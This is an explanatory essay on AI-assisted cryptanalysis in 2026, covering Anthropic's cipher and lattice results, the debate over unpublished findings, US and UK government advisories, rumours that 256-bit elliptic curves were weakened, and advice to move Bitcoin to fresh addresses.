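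The model wrote about a billion tokens for the AES attack, roughly seventy times as many as the Claude model needed to find the core of the 3-SAT algorithm. The comparison is inexact, but overturning a famous theoretical assumption evidently took less work than making a modest gain against a shortened cipher.

Making sure that the AES attack was correct took even longer, with two researchers spending nearly a month on it. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher who has used AI to look for attacks, similarly writes in *AI grinding* that ideas are easy to get and the hard part is getting rid of the bad ones. The need for such checking will slow down work on attacks that are impractical to run. It would hardly slow down a thief, who could test a practical method by trying to recover a key and checking whether it is correct.

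### Gains on other ciphers

Anthropic described preliminary results on other ciphers in the same announcement. The most striking is on LEA, an encryption standard for small devices, in a version reduced to 13 of its 24 rounds.

| Scheme | Version attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack found with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | small 256 setting | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | impractical | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
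| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 steps | under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | 2^90 decryptions | practical |

A desktop computer can do perhaps 2^45 cipher operations in an hour, so the LEA attack removed roughly 40 bits of security. The attack also complicates Drake's contrast between curves and hash functions. LEA mixes data by addition, rotation and XOR, the same three operations as the BLAKE3 hash function, and an AI system still found a much better attack on 13 rounds of it. Anthropic's attack doesn't apply to the full cipher, which has eleven more rounds. Designers of this kind of cipher can add rounds as a safety margin, which isn't possible with a 256-bit elliptic curve.

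Anthropic improved attacks on SHA-1, the Salsa20 cipher and the Poseidon hash function by less than a factor of ten each. The company stressed that none of its findings required changes to software in use. It also pointed out that a year earlier its models couldn't attack even the most basic ciphers. That rate of progress is a better reason for concern than any single result in the table.

### The origin of the NIST curves

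Anthropic's next announcement did concern elliptic curves, and some people misunderstood it. On 16 October the company published a study of how the US government's standard curves, including P-256, were created in the late 1990s. Anyone can check that each curve follows from its published seed, but nobody outside the government could explain where the seeds came from. If one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could in principle have found such a curve by trying about a million seeds.

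Claude traced how the curves had been generated, and what it found removed that suspicion. Stone quotes Anthropic's statement that the study is "not a cryptographic break, new attack, or weakness in the ECDSA curves", and that nobody needs to act on it. The study also didn't concern secp256k1, which isn't a NIST curve.

Five days later, on the podcast Moonshots, co-host Alexander Wissner-Gross said the post showed models could "probably achieve astonishing inversion attacks against crypto systems". Anthropic did not find this. The study solved a historical puzzle about public numbers, and knowing how a curve was chosen doesn't make it any easier to derive a private key from a public key on that curve.

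### The lattice papers of 30 November

The four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November concerned schemes people already use. Lattices are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on such problems.

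Both standards use structured lattices. For example, a computer can store one row of 256 numbers and calculate the rest of a 256-by-256 table from it. This makes the keys much smaller, but it also creates a pattern that an attacker could try to exploit.

In the main paper, an unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that, for large enough keys, beats all earlier ones on some of the problems behind the two standards. According to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), those keys are much larger than any in use, and at real key sizes the algorithm is "dramatically slower" than existing methods. It would also need a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. Anthropic tried to extend the result to a practical threat and could not.

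Anthropic still recommended the two standards, but said the paper had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. This is roughly what Green had hoped for in July, since people learned something about which problems to trust before anyone could exploit the weakness.

Anthropic had shown drafts to the US government and to a group of outside cryptographers known as CIRG. The same evening, the group published a statement that Mowshowitz summarises as "no short term danger". The NSA issued an advisory two days later, but in response to other findings, which the companies had not published.

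The lattice and 3-SAT algorithms are both major theoretical advances on problems that experts considered hard, and both are slower than existing methods at every problem size that matters today. Lattice researchers have more reason to worry, because Anthropic interpreted its own result as a limited sign that more weaknesses might be found.

### What this implies for curves

By the end of November, AI had publicly weakened a proposed signature scheme and several simplified ciphers, but not secp256k1, P-256 or any other elliptic curve in use. Lindell's statement about the evidence still held for published work on curves, but no longer for decades-old hardness assumptions in general.

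Anthropic's attacks mostly made the largest gains on the algorithms researchers had studied least. HAWK was only a few years old, and shortened LEA had attracted far less attention than AES or SHA-1, on which the improvements were modest. Researchers have studied elliptic curves for four decades, so this pattern would suggest that any gains will be small at first, giving coin holders some warning. But researchers had also used the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years, and the first public sign of trouble was its complete refutation.

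## Did the lack of published cryptography results suggest secrecy?

Torpey reports that Drake, in his 7 October post, saw the small amount of cryptography in OpenAI's release and similar ones as a sign of government interference.

The inference of secrecy was weak on the evidence available that day. OpenAI's release would probably have contained little cryptography even without interference. In the case Drake knew firsthand, the researchers announced their result and withheld only the method. By the end of November there were better reasons to think that AI companies had unpublished results, but those reasons suggested the companies' own caution more than government censorship.

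### When silence is evidence

Missing papers are evidence of suppression only if somebody would probably have published them otherwise. Readers may wonder why a newspaper that prints the football scores every Monday left them out one week, but not why a gardening magazine doesn't print them.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI companies are holding back important cryptographic results, and a 90% chance that they would have published some by now if they weren't. When none appear, the 10% should rise to about 53%. If you had put the chance of publication at only 20%, it should rise to about 12%.

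Drake's critics could reasonably use the lower figure. Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost at least a hundred times as much as OpenAI's average October result. A company that spends that much less on each problem shouldn't expect to find many attacks.

The number of cryptographic problems OpenAI tried also matters. If the problems were independent and the model's overall success rate of 9% applied to each, there would be no successes to report from ten cryptographic problems 39% of the time, and from fifty less than 1% of the time. Outsiders didn't know whether the actual number was closer to ten or fifty, because OpenAI hadn't explained how it chose the problems.

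At least three other explanations fit the small number of published cryptography results as well as censorship does. The models might have found nothing important, the companies might have avoided the subject, or the companies might have warned the people affected and delayed publication.

In July, Anthropic had published attacks on HAWK and shortened AES even though they came from a model it hadn't released, as Matthew Green noted in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026). This also complicated Drake's suspicion, because it showed that no general ban stopped AI companies from publishing attacks on ciphers.

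Drake could reply that those attacks were safe to publish, since HAWK was only a candidate standard and nobody protects data with seven-round AES. A censor might allow such papers and block only the dangerous ones. But then the public would see no dangerous results whether or not any existed, so the lack of published ones couldn't support Drake's suspicion.

For the same reason, the published record can't prove Drake's critics right. He could agree with Lucien Bourdon's comment about the lack of credible published research against ECDSA, because he was worried about unpublished research.

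### The paper Drake had worked on

The Google paper Drake co-wrote in March 2026 gave him a better reason for suspicion. In it, Babbush and colleagues reported how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates two designs for running Shor's algorithm against secp256k1 would need. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive basic operations, and their number largely determines how long the calculation takes.

| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
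|---|---|---|
| Earlier design with the fewest qubits | 1,100 | more than 100 billion |
| Earlier design with the fewest gates | more than 2,200 | about 200 million |
| Google's design with fewer qubits | at most 1,200 | at most 90 million |
| Google's design with fewer gates | at most 1,450 | at most 70 million |

An earlier estimate put the number of physical qubits at about 9 million, nearly 20 times as many as either Google design would need.

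The Google team had previously published its methods in full, including its best attack on RSA encryption. This time it withheld the circuits, the detailed instructions a quantum computer would follow, because it thought that criminals or hostile governments might use them. It still published the computing resources the attack would need, since people who overestimate the difficulty of an attack may put off preparing for it. Software companies usually get a few months to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. Babbush and colleagues argued that replacing elliptic curves will take much longer, which justifies a longer delay.

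Readers had reason to be suspicious of numbers published without a method, particularly in cryptocurrency, where a frightening claim can move prices. The team addressed this with a zero-knowledge proof, which let anyone confirm that a secret circuit of the stated size had passed about 9,000 random tests. In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) showed that bugs in the software let the security firm forge such a proof, but Google fixed the bugs and its scientific claims were unaffected.

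### Was it censorship?

*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), Google's announcement of the paper, confirmed the contact with the US government but didn't say what the officials had asked for. Both the announcement and the paper present the secrecy as the researchers' own policy, and in the announcement Babbush and Neven urge other teams to adopt it.

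Drake called this academic censorship, and as a co-author he may know about pressure that the paper leaves out. But the public record shows only that the team talked to the government and then withheld its method, not that the government made them withhold it.

Even if it did, the case would be a poor precedent for October. Google publicly reported that the attack needed fewer resources than before, said how many fewer, and urged cryptocurrency developers to start replacing their signatures. An AI company that followed this example after finding a fast attack on elliptic curves would have warned the public without revealing the method, but Drake was trying to explain why there had been no warning at all.

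According to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*, which summarises a post Drake wrote on 2 June, he also said that Craig Gidney, one of the Google co-authors, had found the same improvement about a year earlier and kept it to himself because of pressure to censor it. If so, this would be a closer match, because a discovery about breaking secp256k1 stayed secret for a year without any announcement. But the claim is second-hand, and Drake was using it to argue that such things happen.

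An AI company would also have more reason to stay silent than Google had, because thieves could use a fast classical method immediately, and even announcing that one existed would prompt others to look for it.

### How long the secret lasted

Google's method stayed secret for about two months. In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, by the French researcher Schrottenloher (2026), described a design that needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He put Google's improvement over the earlier low-gate design at a factor of two to three in both qubits and gates.

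Other people soon improved on Google's figures in a public contest. EtherWorld reports that by 2 June the contestants had beaten Google's circuit by 8.4%, measured by qubits multiplied by gates. Some were amateurs who had AI systems search for improvements. The contestants checked their entries with the program Google had written for its zero-knowledge proof, which was meant to keep Google's method secret.

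The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had guessed in *Google’s Quantum Crypto Paper Tells You Quite a Lot* that three to five specialists could get within two or three times Google's gate count in six to twelve months. Schrottenloher did better than that in much less time. Goertzel also argued that secrecy generally gains little, because other groups tend to make the same discoveries.

This makes a long-lasting cover-up less plausible, but the rediscoverers already knew that a better design existed and roughly what resources it required, so they knew where to look and when to stop. Somebody searching for an unannounced attack on elliptic curves wouldn't know whether one existed. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within the same few weeks. If their models are also about equally good at finding attacks, a government that wanted to hide one would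 have to silence both companies, and eventually their competitors abroad.

### OpenAI's instruction to its researchers

There is some evidence that OpenAI was avoiding the subject. On 30 November, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Chen wanted any such work kept "need-to-know". In the internal message, Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI declined to comment.

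The instruction probably came after the October release, since the report called the instruction recent. It therefore doesn't explain why that release contained so little cryptography, unless OpenAI was already following a similar policy informally. Telling people to stop also suggests that some had been doing this work or were about to. Chen might have acted because a model had found something alarming, or because he had seen models solve other famous problems and guessed what might come next.

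Whatever his reason, outsiders can now learn very little from OpenAI's silence. If researchers follow the instruction, the company will make fewer discoveries about cryptography and tell fewer people about any it does make. This is secrecy, as Drake suspected, but a company can choose it without a government order.

### Aaronson's "bombshells"

Five days before that report, on 25 November, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that AI companies were "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography. He was much less sure what the bombshells were, and worried that the details had been garbled in the retelling. He told readers who wanted rumours about ECDSA to look elsewhere.

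Two days later, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) said he had specific information about one coming result, a major theoretical advance that would not put any current system in imminent danger. He had also heard endless rumours of more dangerous discoveries, but had nothing specific to support them. He took them seriously because earlier rumours about mathematics at the same companies had proved correct. He also thought it would be astonishing luck if every cryptographic system in use survived superhuman AI mathematicians unharmed.

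*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) explained on 30 November that the result he knew about was Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which the company released a few hours later. Anthropic had already briefed many cryptographers. One of them, Charles Hoskinson, had posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's paper on 29 November so that he could later prove he had known it. By the next morning, Michael DeBono had recovered the title by using AI models to guess plausible ones until a hash matched. A hash can't hide something that people can guess, and a paper's title is far easier to guess than a random public key, so this didn't reveal any weakness in the hash function.

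An AI company did have an important unpublished result in late November, so "the models found nothing" no longer explained the silence well. The episode fits private disclosure much better than censorship. Anthropic had also shown drafts to the US government and still published the papers. Aaronson couldn't see why the company hadn't released the main paper as soon as the rumours started, given that it posed no immediate threat.

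But the result did not support Drake's argument about elliptic curves. The only "bombshell" Aaronson could identify had nothing to do with Bitcoin's signatures, though someone who read on 25 November that AI companies were withholding "bombshells" could easily have concluded that Bitcoin was in trouble.

Many readers jumped to conclusions. In *Cryptopocalypse*, published on 1 December, Recht (2026) condemned the "irresponsible rumor mongering" about AI companies cracking encryption. Mowshowitz thinks much of the early talk came from misreading Aaronson, who had predicted that AI would find algorithms that break systems in use but had not said that it already had.

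Recht's complaint was fair insofar as people were presenting guesses as facts. But the lattice paper didn't account for all of the rumours. Within days, news reports confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately disclosed other findings to the US government. Drake was therefore right that AI companies might keep important cryptographic results from the public, although the reports don't show that the companies already had any on 7 October.

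## What has been disclosed about elliptic curves since the warning?

By 5 December 2026, the US and British governments had both confirmed a discovery that affects cryptography in use, but neither had said that it concerned elliptic curves. Several security experts believe it does, and that 256-bit curves are weaker than people thought. Rumours put the security of those curves at about 85 bits instead of 128. That would be a serious weakening, but much less severe than the break Drake described in October.

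### The American warning

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. NSA (2026) repeated the familiar worry about quantum computers and added that AI companies had privately disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency did not name the systems.

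Officials sounded calmer in a second announcement that day, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. The White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) consulted the companies and judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

Strictly speaking, the agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thought they might mean a barely practical attack that a few rich organisations could run now and others only later. British officials, however, said simply that there was "no immediate threat", according to a report in *The Register* that Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. If they chose their words carefully, they were ruling out even an immediate threat from a few rich attackers.

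The agencies also didn't say how much weaker the systems had become or what an attack would cost. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that officials never said anyone had broken current encryption. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had broken it. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that he called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

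Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, called the warning "quite rare" and said it had surprised him.

The discovery probably concerns public-key cryptography, although that still leaves several possibilities, because the recommended remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum standards replace public-key methods such as RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves. They don't replace AES or SHA-256, so the move wouldn't fix a problem in either of those.

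NIST, which sets the civilian standards, added little on 3 December. After assessing Anthropic's published research, NIST (2026) remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. It also intends to set an earlier date for retiring the standards that quantum computers threaten. Soghoian points out that NIST named no algorithm and didn't seem to address the private disclosures.

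### Confirmation from Britain

On 2 December, many readers couldn't tell whether the NSA was referring to the lattice papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier. The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, which people were already using, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published work (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

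Whitehouse described the discovery as new and valid. He wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and when asked who had made it, he referred the question to the NSA. His statement is therefore not fully independent of the American one, though he vouched for the result in his own agency's name.

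Mowshowitz says press reports later attributed the private findings to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither government has published anything that would let outsiders check the findings.

The British advice was less urgent than the American. The NCSC responded to the NSA's warning by referring organisations to its existing timetable, under which those with the most sensitive systems should finish the most important work by the start of 2031. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, recommended "a measured approach" for most users. Leaving that timetable in place would be strange if criminals were about to start reading bank traffic or forging signatures.

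### What the technology companies did

Late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement supporting a move to post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Eddy (2026), in *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, counts nine companies, but other reports list these eight. The signatories included the two companies that had reportedly made the discoveries and several that run much of the world's computing infrastructure.

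Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, went further on X. His company carries encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. He wrote that Cloudflare had received a briefing, called the matter "a big deal" and said he couldn't give all the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

Prince is the only person quoted here who both said publicly that he had been briefed and named types of cryptography. But he told people what to assume and did not say what the discovery affects. Someone who has promised to keep a secret might name both main public-key systems to avoid revealing which one has the problem.

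Google and Mozilla, which make the Chrome and Firefox browsers, announced on 3 December, within a day of the warning, that they would move away from P-256, according to the timeline that Mowshowitz compiled. P-256 is an elliptic curve that had been a standard choice on the web for years. Of the companies' public actions, this one points most directly to elliptic curves.

Their decision doesn't prove that the curve is weak, because they may have had no more information than anyone else. The NSA's advisory and a widely read analysis that singled out P-256 were already public. A browser maker could reasonably drop the curve because of those alone, since better alternatives were available and it would be embarrassing to have waited if the curve turned out to be weak.

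### Valsorda's reading of the advisory

Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, published that analysis on 2 December. He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought RSA and the larger curve P-384 might be adequate for a while, and saw no new reason to worry about NIST's two lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

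Valsorda first inferred that the attack was classical, meaning it would run on ordinary computers. The news came from AI companies, and none of the announcements mentioned progress in building quantum computers. A better quantum algorithm wouldn't be much of a threat without a machine to run it.

This is plausible but not certain. AI companies could have found a way to attack current systems with a much smaller quantum computer, which would bring the danger closer even if nobody had built one yet. However, the NSA listed the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", which suggests it considered them a separate problem.

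Valsorda found his best clue in the technical advisory that accompanied the NSA's press release. The NSA asked operators to record the algorithms they use and check particularly for any that its two official lists don't approve. The older list, CNSA 1.0, contains conventional algorithms, and the newer one, CNSA 2.0, contains post-quantum ones. As examples of unapproved algorithms, the NSA gave:

- DSA, an older signature scheme that doesn't use curves;
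- elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521;
- EdDSA, a signature scheme that usually runs on a 256-bit curve called Curve25519;
- outdated forms of Diffie–Hellman key exchange;
- pairing-based cryptography.

P-256 isn't named, but the second item covers it. RSA isn't on the list. Valsorda noted that most pairing-based schemes in use also have groups of about 256 bits, so three of the five items involve elliptic-curve systems of that size. DSA and the outdated Diffie–Hellman groups are less interesting because they have almost disappeared from the web.

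The NSA also recommended temporary alternatives for the many organisations that couldn't immediately replace their root certificates, which computers use to decide whose keys to trust. It advised RSA with 3,072-bit keys or P-384, and accepted that some older equipment might need 2,048-bit RSA. Valsorda summed up the document as advice to "get off 256-bit elliptic curves".

The exception for 2,048-bit RSA may support Drake's argument more than the rest of this advice does. RSA with keys of that length is usually estimated to have about 112 bits of security, compared with 128 for P-256. If the NSA still accepted those estimates, it was tolerating the weaker system while telling operators to look for the stronger one. But it tolerated short RSA keys for the sake of old equipment, so the exception may reflect what that equipment can run rather than a judgement about strength.

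Valsorda saw further evidence of haste in the NSA's advice on key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a shared secret. The agency had always discouraged hybrid methods, which combine a conventional method with a post-quantum one, but it now allowed a widely available hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM. An eavesdropper would have to break both parts, so breaking the curve alone would not expose the secret. He took this to mean that the agency wanted people to use whatever post-quantum protection they could get quickly.

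### Hurst's objection

Ryan Hurst, a security specialist who has worked on migrations of this kind, replied within hours. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) says he trusts Valsorda's judgement but read the same list "with less confidence". Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would have expected the advisory to include those choices whether or not anyone had found a new attack.

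This is a strong objection to Valsorda's main clue. The NSA had dropped P-256 from its list for classified systems in 2015, so an inventory of unapproved algorithms had to include it. Existing policy also explains the recommendation of RSA and P-384 as temporary alternatives, since those were the conventional algorithms the agency already approved.

Hurst also had an ordinary explanation for the urgency. The advisory was for people who buy and run equipment that may stay in service for twenty years. If a device can't change the algorithm it uses to check its own software, its owner may have to replace the whole circuit board. A public warning helps buyers demand something better and reaches all their suppliers at once. A deadline was also approaching. As Otto explains, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January.

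Government agencies are slow to make such changes, and Hurst gave the example of DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address system. The White House budget office told federal agencies to adopt it by December 2009. Almost seventeen years later, NIST can still find federal domains without it.

Hurst suspected that the NSA had simply noticed AI improving at mathematics and knew how long its own systems would take to change. He accepted that the joint statement contained real news about disclosed findings, but when he wrote, he considered it an open question whether Anthropic's lattice work had prompted the statement. Whitehouse's remarks the next day made that unlikely.

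Hurst showed that the list is weak evidence, but part of Valsorda's case still holds. The governments have confirmed a new discovery about algorithms in use. The remedy suggests that the discovery concerns public-key cryptography, and the NSA's change of mind about hybrids doesn't follow from its older guidance. These facts fit a weakness in 256-bit curves well, but they would also fit a weakness in RSA, particularly one that affects shorter keys more than longer ones.

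Hurst conceded that Valsorda might be right about the curves. They also agreed that organisations should adopt hybrid key exchange now and start replacing signatures, so most don't need to settle the argument before acting.

### Schneier's source

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, made a more direct claim in an edit to a post of 3 December, saying he had "just heard from a reliable source" about a break of P-256. He added that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people. In the same post, which Tsai quotes, he called the matter "real and important" but thought the panicked statements went too far.

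Schneier has a reputation to protect, so he presumably wouldn't repeat such a claim unless he trusted the source. But readers know nothing about the source, including whether that person had seen the result or had reached the same conclusion as Valsorda without seeing it.

His reminder about the word "broken" also matters, because cryptographers might use it for a loss of 20 bits of security, which would still leave an attack far from practical. Schneier's sentence could mean that, a practical attack, or anything in between.

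Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly had also concluded by 4 December that the evidence leaned towards weakened curves, and that people might need to replace them within months. In EconoTimes' *Dragonfly Managing Partner Says ECC Migration Timeline Could Be Months, Not Years* (2026), he attributes his change of assessment to Drake's confidence that the discovery concerned elliptic curves and to the odds on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events.

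Counting opinions can overstate the evidence when people rely on one another. Drake may have relied on Valsorda, the gamblers on Drake, and Qureshi on both. By the end of the week many informed people believed that 256-bit curves had a problem, but they may have had only two or three independent pieces of evidence among them. The people who knew the details were the most likely to correct a mistake, but according to Soghoian they had promised to keep those details secret, and academic cryptographers had said very little.

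### The rumoured fall to 85 bits

The most specific claim is a rumour, and it is also the least reliable. On 5 December, the mathematical consultant John D. Cook described in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) how the rumours had changed over about two weeks. People first wrote that "encryption is broken", then that both RSA and elliptic curves were. By the time Cook wrote, they were speculating that a new algorithm reduces an elliptic-curve key's bits of security from half the key's length to a third, and that RSA is unaffected.

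Cook found this version more believable than the earlier ones, but he presented it as speculation and didn't say where he had heard it. No government, company or named researcher has confirmed the rumour.

If it were true, a 256-bit curve would have about 85 bits of security instead of 128. An attack would take roughly 7 trillion times less work than the rho method, the best published method. Cook compares the two in terms of energy: the 85-bit attack would take enough to boil a lake, and a 128-bit attack enough to boil all the water on Earth. He suggests that the energy for the 85-bit attack might cost about $100 million, though his rough calculations ranged from $10 million to $1 billion.

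If the same rumour is true, P-384 provides exactly 128 bits of security, the level that people had expected from 256-bit curves. The NSA has preferred P-384 for years, so some people have speculated that it knew about the attack a decade ago. The 128-bit figure is consistent with that, but an agency that protects secrets for decades could have wanted a larger safety margin anyway, and Whitehouse called the discovery new. Soghoian observes that only people with access to classified information can say what the NSA knew.

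On 1 December, EconoTimes mentioned a separate finding that would solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in subexponential time, although no existing computer could use it against current wallets. This can't be the result Cook describes, because the method in Cook's rumour still takes exponential time, with the work doubling for every three bits added to the key. With a subexponential method, each doubling of the work requires more extra bits than the last. The subexponential method would be much faster for large enough keys, but as with the 3-SAT algorithm, that may not help at any size people use.

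At least one rumour was false. On 4 December, the investor Martin Shkreli claimed that someone had proved P = BQP. This would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including the discrete logarithm problem that ECDSA relies on. Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied the claim, and Mowshowitz describes Shkreli's post as trolling.

### Bitcoin's curve

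None of the official statements mentions secp256k1, the curve that protects bitcoin and ether. Valsorda named P-256 and the Curve25519 family, and Schneier named only P-256.

The NSA's phrase "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521" covers secp256k1, but the agency never approved that curve for classified systems, so the phrase would cover it however secure it was.

The rumour that Cook reports applies to elliptic-curve keys in general, and he assumes that these include Bitcoin's. Valsorda thinks the advisory implicates P-256, Curve25519 and the usual pairing-based curves, which have different equations and primes but are all about the same size. A problem that affected all of them would probably also affect secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. If Schneier's source is right but the problem is limited to P-256, Bitcoin might be unaffected.

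EconoTimes suggested that secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, may be more exposed than other curves because of the symmetry that speeds up its arithmetic. The only published attack that uses this symmetry reduces the curve's security by less than one bit. As of 5 December, then, the case for a weakness in secp256k1 depended on inference and rumour.

### Drake's statements in December

According to EconoTimes, Drake later gave a more specific timeline, saying that attacks using ordinary computers might appear in 2027 or 2028. He also said that the Ethereum Foundation had created a team to study attacks on elliptic curves and given it access to undisclosed advanced AI models.

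This window is compatible with his October warning. It would open less than three months after that post, which fits a worst case of months, and close at the end of 2028. It's also easier to check than the warning, since people can see in 2029 whether an attack appeared. But Drake seems to have given no probability, so he won't necessarily have been wrong if none did.

A day later, EconoTimes reported that Drake ranked RSA first among the major systems AI might attack, ahead of elliptic curves. Within two days he was confident enough that the new discovery concerned curves to change Qureshi's mind. The two views are compatible, because he was first predicting what AI might break next and then interpreting the news. But if he had already known about a serious weakness in curves and not in RSA, he probably wouldn't have ranked RSA first.

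Drake also thought a company could prove that a break was possible without revealing the method. He estimated that the best downloadable models were about nine months behind the unreleased ones, and thought blockchains could use that time to change their signatures. Schneier made a similar point about OpenAI's decision to keep its researchers away from cryptography, which he expected to help for "a few months, until the open-source models catch up".

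In early December Drake wrote, "If you hold less than $10M in assets, no action is currently required," as quoted by Cook. He added that small wallets were safe and warned people about scams. Frightened owners are easy targets for thieves who offer to help them move their coins.

### Would 85 bits count as a break?

In October, Drake gave the example of a break that recovers a key within a week on existing hardware, such as a large GPU cluster. The table shows how long it would take to recover one key on a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each performing ten billion steps of the attack per second. It also lists Drake's estimates of who could attack at each level, as EconoTimes reports them.

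| Bits of security | Time per key on the example cluster | Drake's estimate of who could attack |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (best published attack) | 11 quadrillion years | nobody |
| 100 | 40 million years | beyond even nation states |
| about 85 (rumoured) | 1,500 years | no estimate reported |
| 80 | 38 years | possibly a nation state |
| 60 | 19 minutes | anyone with a large GPU cluster |

At 85 bits, the cluster would be about 80,000 times too slow to finish in a week. It could manage about 69 bits in that time, so Drake's threshold of 60 bits is stricter than this example requires. The rumoured attack would be a weakening and not a break in Drake's sense on either figure, and it would still be about 25 bits away from his threshold.

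That gap is much smaller than the 68 bits that separated the curves from his threshold in October. If the rumour is accurate, one discovery removed 43 bits. Valsorda warned that "attacks only get better", but the next improvement might be tiny. Published research on the rho method saved less than one bit in the four decades after the method was discovered.

Cook's prices seem to conflict with the figure of 1,500 years on the example cluster. Cook's range for an attack, $10 million to $1 billion, is within the budget of many governments and some companies. At a dollar per GPU-hour, 1,500 years on the cluster would cost more than $1 trillion. By Cook's prices, a 60-bit attack would cost no more than about $25 and would not need a large cluster.

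Most of this difference probably comes from the hardware. Cook estimated the energy cost and noted that the result depends on how specialised the machines are. A chip that does only one calculation can be thousands of times more efficient than a GPU. Bitcoin-mining chips are an example, but they only compute hashes, so they can't add points on a curve. An attacker would have to design and manufacture new chips, and Cook's figures don't include that expense. A government might do this and end up with an affordable attack, but it still wouldn't meet Drake's October definition because the hardware wouldn't have existed beforehand.

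Cook suggests that Drake's $10 million limit may come from a similar calculation, because a thief wouldn't spend more on an attack than the wallet contains. The limit matches the bottom of Cook's range, but EconoTimes had already reported a threshold of "about $10 million or 50 BTC" on 2 December, three days before Cook wrote about the 85-bit rumour. Those two amounts aren't equivalent, since 50 bitcoin were worth about $2.7 million at that week's prices. Drake may simply have picked round numbers.

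His reassurance also assumes that a thief has to pay the full price for every key. If a new method allowed the same bulk saving as the rho method, a million keys would cost about a thousand times as much as one. If one key cost $10 million, a million would cost $10 billion, or $10,000 each. A wallet holding far less than $10 million could then be worth attacking along with the others, provided its public key was exposed.

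## Would his advice to move coins to fresh addresses protect them?

Bunker mode would protect most coins against the kind of break Drake described until their owners spend them, because a thief can't start working on a public key that nobody has seen. But the advice suits Bitcoin better than Ethereum, it can't help coins whose owners have lost their keys, and people can undo the protection by accident. The protection is also temporary, because owners eventually want to spend. Ethereum's developers don't expect to finish replacing its signatures before the end of 2028, and Bitcoin's developers have set no date for replacing theirs.

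### One coin in bunker mode

Suppose Carol keeps 10 bitcoin at an address she has paid from before, so that its public key is already on the blockchain. To follow Drake's advice, she would do this:

1. Her wallet creates a new address that shows only a hash of its public key. A "bc1q" address will do, but a "bc1p" one won't.
2. She sends all 10 bitcoin there. She signs with the old key, which was public anyway, and nobody else has seen the new one.
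3. A year later she pays Dave 1 bitcoin. Her new public key becomes visible as soon as she broadcasts the payment.
4. The same payment sends the other 9 bitcoin, minus a fee, to a third address that has never signed anything. Once a block includes the payment, the second address is empty and its exposed key is worthless to a thief.

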